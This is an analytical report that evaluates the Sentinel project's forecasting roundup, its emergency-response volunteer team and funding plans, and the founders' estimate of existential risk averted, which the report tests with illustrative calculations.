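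They are also an unusually friendly group, since people who decide against giving rarely comment to explain why. Several donors knew the founders or were backing them personally. Sempere counts Sevilla among his peers, and Sevilla wrote that he was more cautious about the emergency team but willing to bet on Sempere's vision. Such trust is a good reason to fund a new project, but an outsider learns less about the roundup from it than from a stranger's comment.

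The founders reported notable readers at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, the US government and DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, as well as diplomats and investors. If Sentinel's strategy works, a few readers like these could matter more than thousands of others. But a subscriber who works at OpenAI may be reading out of private interest, and the founders did not say what any of these people had done with the information. They also named eight people and groups, including the DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda, the podcast host Rob Wiblin and the campaign group PauseAI, who had "endorsed or amplified" Sentinel on Twitter, which could mean a considered recommendation or a single repost.

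A more concrete case is *H5N1: Much More Than You Wanted To Know*, Alexander's long essay on bird flu, to which Sentinel contributed. The strategy worked as intended there, because a small team's analysis reached the audience of one of the most widely read bloggers in its field. The case shows that the analysis reached readers, but not that it changed what they did.

Sentinel (2025) tried to find out more through a reader survey, which asked subscribers how likely they were to recommend the roundup on a scale from 0 to 10, which item had struck them most, and where they worked. The most useful question was "What have you used Sentinel for?", because the answers could include the decisions that are missing from the donors' comments. Sentinel does not appear to have published the results. Subscribers willing to spend five minutes on a form that also invited testimonials would tend to be enthusiastic.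 Even so, a full list of the uses they reported, with the number who could name none, would be better evidence of usefulness than anything in the fundraising appeals.

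## Emergency response and the estimate of risk averted

Sentinel's founders originally planned to act on their warnings themselves, through volunteers who would hear from the forecasters first, rather than leave it to readers to act.

### The reserve team

In the 2024 memo, Sempere and Sur gave the emergency response team two jobs. If an organisation with the right expertise existed, the volunteers would try to get it to act sooner by writing to the people inside it who could make that happen. If no such organisation existed or was willing to act, the volunteers would do the work themselves until someone more capable took over. The founders thought this second job mattered more. Between emergencies, the volunteers would practise on smaller events and work out how to reach influential people quickly.

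The memo includes a hypothetical case in which someone uses AI to persuade large numbers of people, perhaps to make them evacuate a city as a distraction from another operation. Once the forecasters noticed small tests, the responders would try to trace who was running them and guess the eventual target. They would find out whether software could recognise the AI's messages and, if so, pay engineers to put it online. During the campaign, they would collect the AI's arguments from people who had received them and look for facts that refuted them. These steps are sensible, but a few volunteers would struggle to take them in time, and large technology companies can trace such campaigns with data that volunteers lack.

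*Emergency response team*, an undated Sentinel recruitment page, described the ideal recruit as capable and independent, probably without a traditional job. Sentinel called such people "capable strays". They had to warn their other projects that an emergency would come first. Sentinel suggested that if the team had existed in February 2022, it might have flown people out of Ukraine before the draft began.

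By August 2024 the team had ten members: the two founders, the biosecurity consultant Alex Demarsh, who was mostly an adviser, and seven other reservists. These seven included Leech, from the original ALERT project, and Vivian Belenky, a biosecurity researcher. Later that year a commenter on Manifund, who said their own ability to respond quickly depended on a lot of infrastructure, asked to see the team's operating documents. Sur replied that there were none yet. The team had the weekly minutes and a Slack workspace for raising an alert and coordinating.

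Sempere has mentioned one real exercise, a trial run during Iran's attacks on Israel, apparently those of April 2024. He described it only briefly in his progress update on Manifund and did not explain what the volunteers did or learned. He also wrote there that the foresight team was "going great" and the response team was going well, "but less so". He felt much better about Sentinel's chances of detecting a Chinese invasion of Taiwan two weeks or a few days ahead than "about our ability to do anything about it".

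### From reservists to an alert system

The cheapest plan in the 2024 memo set aside $50,000 a year for emergency response. The founders promised 20 reservists, with expertise ranging from medicine to nuclear weapons, and training in high-stakes decisions. They also promised three reports on real interventions, using small emergencies if no large ones occurred. The more expensive plans had 30 or 40 reservists.

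In November 2025, rai and NunoSempere wrote that they had "de-emphasized" emergency response that year because of funding constraints. Sentinel does not appear to have published any of the three reports.

Lack of money only partly explains this. By then the founders had partly funded every branch of their work except emergency response. Some of the money may have come too late in the year or with conditions, but the founders evidently also ranked response below their other work. In his application to ACX Grants, Sempere wrote that $50,000 to $100,000 would pay for another programmer, a marketer or a response person, so response was competing with software and publicity for the same money.

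The founders had also changed their minds about the design. They still liked the idea of people who had agreed in advance to help, but they now considered the reserve team "unnecessarily limiting and not scalable", partly because they had to recruit everyone themselves. They proposed four replacements:

| Proposal | Cost | What it would provide |
|---|---|---|
| Alert system | $130,000 for development and the first year | Warnings by text message, phone call, Signal or email, and a record of each volunteer's skills |
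| Head of emergency response | $150,000 a year | Someone to write crisis plans, run drills and negotiate with partners in advance |
| Rapid deployment fund | $100,000 | Money available within 24 hours for travel, protective equipment or sequencing a new pathogen |
| Drills | $45,000 for three | Practice on small problems, with pay for participants |

The total is $425,000, more than eight times the cheapest 2024 plan, although the $100,000 fund would go unspent in a quiet year.

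An open signup system could reach far more people than the founders could recruit personally, and a longer list is more likely to include, say, a virologist who speaks Mandarin. But someone who filled in a form is less dependable than a friend who has promised to set aside everything else and help. Sempere had already lost most of ALERT's volunteers at the signup stage. The drills would show how many people respond to an alert. At $15,000 each, they look like the best value of the four proposals, because nobody yet knows whether Sentinel can turn a warning into action.

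The founders also hoped to persuade people who had not signed up with Sentinel to act. Their example was *Seeing the Smoke*, an essay in which Jacob Falkovich urged readers to take COVID-19 seriously. They thought the essay helped mainly by giving readers permission to worry, more than by teaching them facts about epidemiology. They wanted Sentinel to stake its reputation in the same way when it became convinced of a danger early. This kind of response can work without reservists, but only if readers trust the weekly roundup.

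Sentinel does not appear to have announced building the alert system, setting up the fund, hiring a head of response or holding the drills. On an undated plain-text version of its website, Sentinel lists nine people, including both founders, in a "somewhat inactive" emergency response team, and says it is "potentially" looking for someone to lead the work. That wording may be older than the proposals.

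The team developed one tool partly for emergency response, an AI wargaming program called grim. *Scaling Wargaming for Global Catastrophic Risks with AI* says it was meant to let organisations explore many more catastrophe scenarios and to improve Sentinel's ability to respond. Wargames can prepare people to make decisions under pressure, but they cannot show whether volunteers will turn up or officials will answer the phone in a real emergency.

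### Should Sentinel only forecast?

Some early sceptics told the founders to focus on foresight and leave emergency response to others. The two jobs need different skills, and all the evidence of Sentinel's talent is in forecasting. A badly run intervention could also damage the reputation that makes its warnings worth reading.

Sempere and Sur conceded that the response arm was unproven, but wanted to test it because it might be very valuable. They argued that responders who work alongside forecasters can start sooner, and can learn which dangers are growing in time to recruit people with the right skills. The founders also trusted talented independents more than governments, and more than emergency professionals, who may be used to earthquakes and too sceptical of speculative threats.

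Speed is a weaker argument for Sentinel having its own response capacity than it seems, because a forecaster can call a hospital network or a relief charity as quickly as they can call a volunteer, and the charity may already have trucks. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network, which Sentinel names as an inspiration, provides warnings and analysis and leaves the delivery of food to others. It is useful because aid agencies with food and money pay attention to it. The best reason for Sentinel to have some response capacity of its own is that it has no such partner for most of the dangers it follows, and for a new kind of threat there may be no agency to call.

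Donors to the 2024 Manifund campaign were divided over the emergency team. Sevilla was wary of it, but Robert Cousineau gave mainly because of it. Denain called it a riskier bet than the roundup but thought it made sense, because he and the people around him tended to research too much and act too little. The founders' offer to test the idea answered the doubters well, but Sentinel then did little of the testing, so the team is still about as unproven as it was in 2024.

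### The estimate of 3.5 basis points

In November 2025, founders rai and NunoSempere nevertheless estimated that Sentinel would avert 3.5 basis points of existential risk at full funding, with a range of 0.4 to 11. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, so if the risk were 10%, a fully funded Sentinel would lower it to 9.965%. They also estimated 0.27 to 7.2 basis points per million dollars, which implies that full funding costs about $1.5 million, close to the $1.6 million budget.

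They compared this with a simple benchmark, the total money available to prevent existential risk divided by the total risk. Their example has $20 billion available against a 10% risk, which is 1,000 basis points:

$$\frac{\$20\text{ billion}}{1{,}000\text{ basis points}} = \$20\text{ million per basis point}$$

This equals 0.05 basis points per million dollars. Sentinel's range is therefore about 5 to 140 times the benchmark. On the central estimate, a fully funded Sentinel would remove 0.35% of all existential risk with 0.008% of the money.

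The founders said in their 2024 campaign that this benchmark is appealing because existential risk would fall to zero if every project beat it and donors spent all the money. But the benchmark is an average, and a donor choosing where to give needs to compare a project with the best available alternative. If the easiest opportunities are taken first, the first projects in a field should do much better than average, so a project could beat the benchmark tenfold and still be a worse choice than another. The benchmark also depends on two very rough numbers. If the total risk were 20% instead of 10%, Sentinel would need to avert twice as much risk per dollar to meet it.

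The founders called the estimate a lower bound in one sense, because they had not counted what other projects might learn from Sentinel or the general value of helping people understand the news. They also warned that it might be too optimistic because it was their own. The estimate is in units of existential risk, so it would also leave out a benefit such as saving thousands of lives in a pandemic that never threatened humanity's survival.

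The most serious problem is that the figure assumes full funding. In November 2025 Sentinel had less than half of its budget and none of the money for emergency response, yet the founders wrote in the same post that "a big chunk" of its impact depends on how people use its forecasts in a large catastrophe.

### Testing the estimate as a chain

The founders put their assumptions in an interactive model and invited readers to change them. They recommended a tool for turning probabilities into beta distributions, which are ranges of values between 0 and 1, so at least some of the inputs are probabilities with uncertainty around them. A simpler calculation is enough to show what an estimate of this size requires:

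$$\text{Basis points averted} = 10{,}000 \times C \times V \times E \times A$$

Here *C* is the chance of an existential catastrophe in a given year, and *V* is the share of such catastrophes that would give public signs in time. *E* is the chance that Sentinel notices the signs and warns people earlier than anyone else would have. *A* is the share of the danger that people remove by acting on the warning.

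Samotsvety (2024) offers some evidence about how often large disasters happen. It gave a 23% chance that war would kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years, and a 22% chance that a natural pandemic would. But humanity has survived many disasters of that size, so *C* must be far smaller than these figures suggest. For *E*, Sentinel must do more than be right. Sempere's forecast of the invasion of Ukraine, for instance, gave little notice beyond the US government's public warnings.

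The least is known about *A*. Flying people out of Ukraine would have saved some of them from the war without making human extinction any less likely. Another idea on Sentinel's recruitment page is more relevant to extinction. If something blocked out the sun and harvests failed, the responders could help start turning wood into food, following plans by ALLFED, a group that studies how to feed people after such disasters. *A* could even be negative if a false alarm caused a panic or made a military crisis worse.

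Munn strongly supported Sentinel but listed his uncertainties in very rough order of how much they affected his view. The top two, which were not part of the formula, were whether Sentinel could grow successfully and whether other commitments, such as a belief that advanced AI is very near or a concern for animal suffering, should outweigh all of this. He ranked whether Sentinel could prevent or reduce a catastrophe it had forecast above whether it could forecast one. Near the bottom was how many catastrophes are of a kind that Sentinel could do anything about.

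The numbers in the next table are illustrative. They are based on a budget of $1.6 million and a *C* of 1% a year, which is roughly a 10% risk spread over a decade. At that budget, Sentinel meets the benchmark if it averts 0.08 basis points of risk.

| Share of the danger removed by acting (*A*) | Generous case: *V* = 50%, *E* = 30% | Harsher case: *V* = 20%, *E* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.75 basis points (47 times the benchmark) | 0.5 (6 times) |
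| 5% | 0.75 (9 times) | 0.1 (1.3 times) |
| 1% | 0.15 (1.9 times) | 0.02 (a quarter) |
| 0.1% | 0.015 (a fifth) | 0.002 (a fortieth) |

Even in the generous case, people acting on Sentinel's warnings would have to remove almost a quarter of the danger to reach the founders' estimate of 3.5 basis points. In the harsher case they could not reach it, because removing the whole danger would avert only 2 basis points. The claim that Sentinel beats the benchmark is easier to defend, because it requires an *A* of only about 0.5% in the generous case and 4% in the harsher one.

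The founders' range also looks too narrow. Its top is about 27 times its bottom. If they had multiplied four independent and equally uncertain quantities, the top of each quantity's range would be only about five times the bottom. That is a lot of confidence about *A*, when the only public evidence from Sentinel's own responders is one trial run that Sempere barely described.

The same arithmetic gives some support to the founders' reply to the sceptics. By their benchmark, $425,000 of emergency response would have to avert about 0.02 basis points of risk, which would require raising *A* by about 0.14 percentage points in the generous case or one percentage point in the harsher one. A good response team could plausibly do that, and a few drills would be a cheap way to start testing whether it can.
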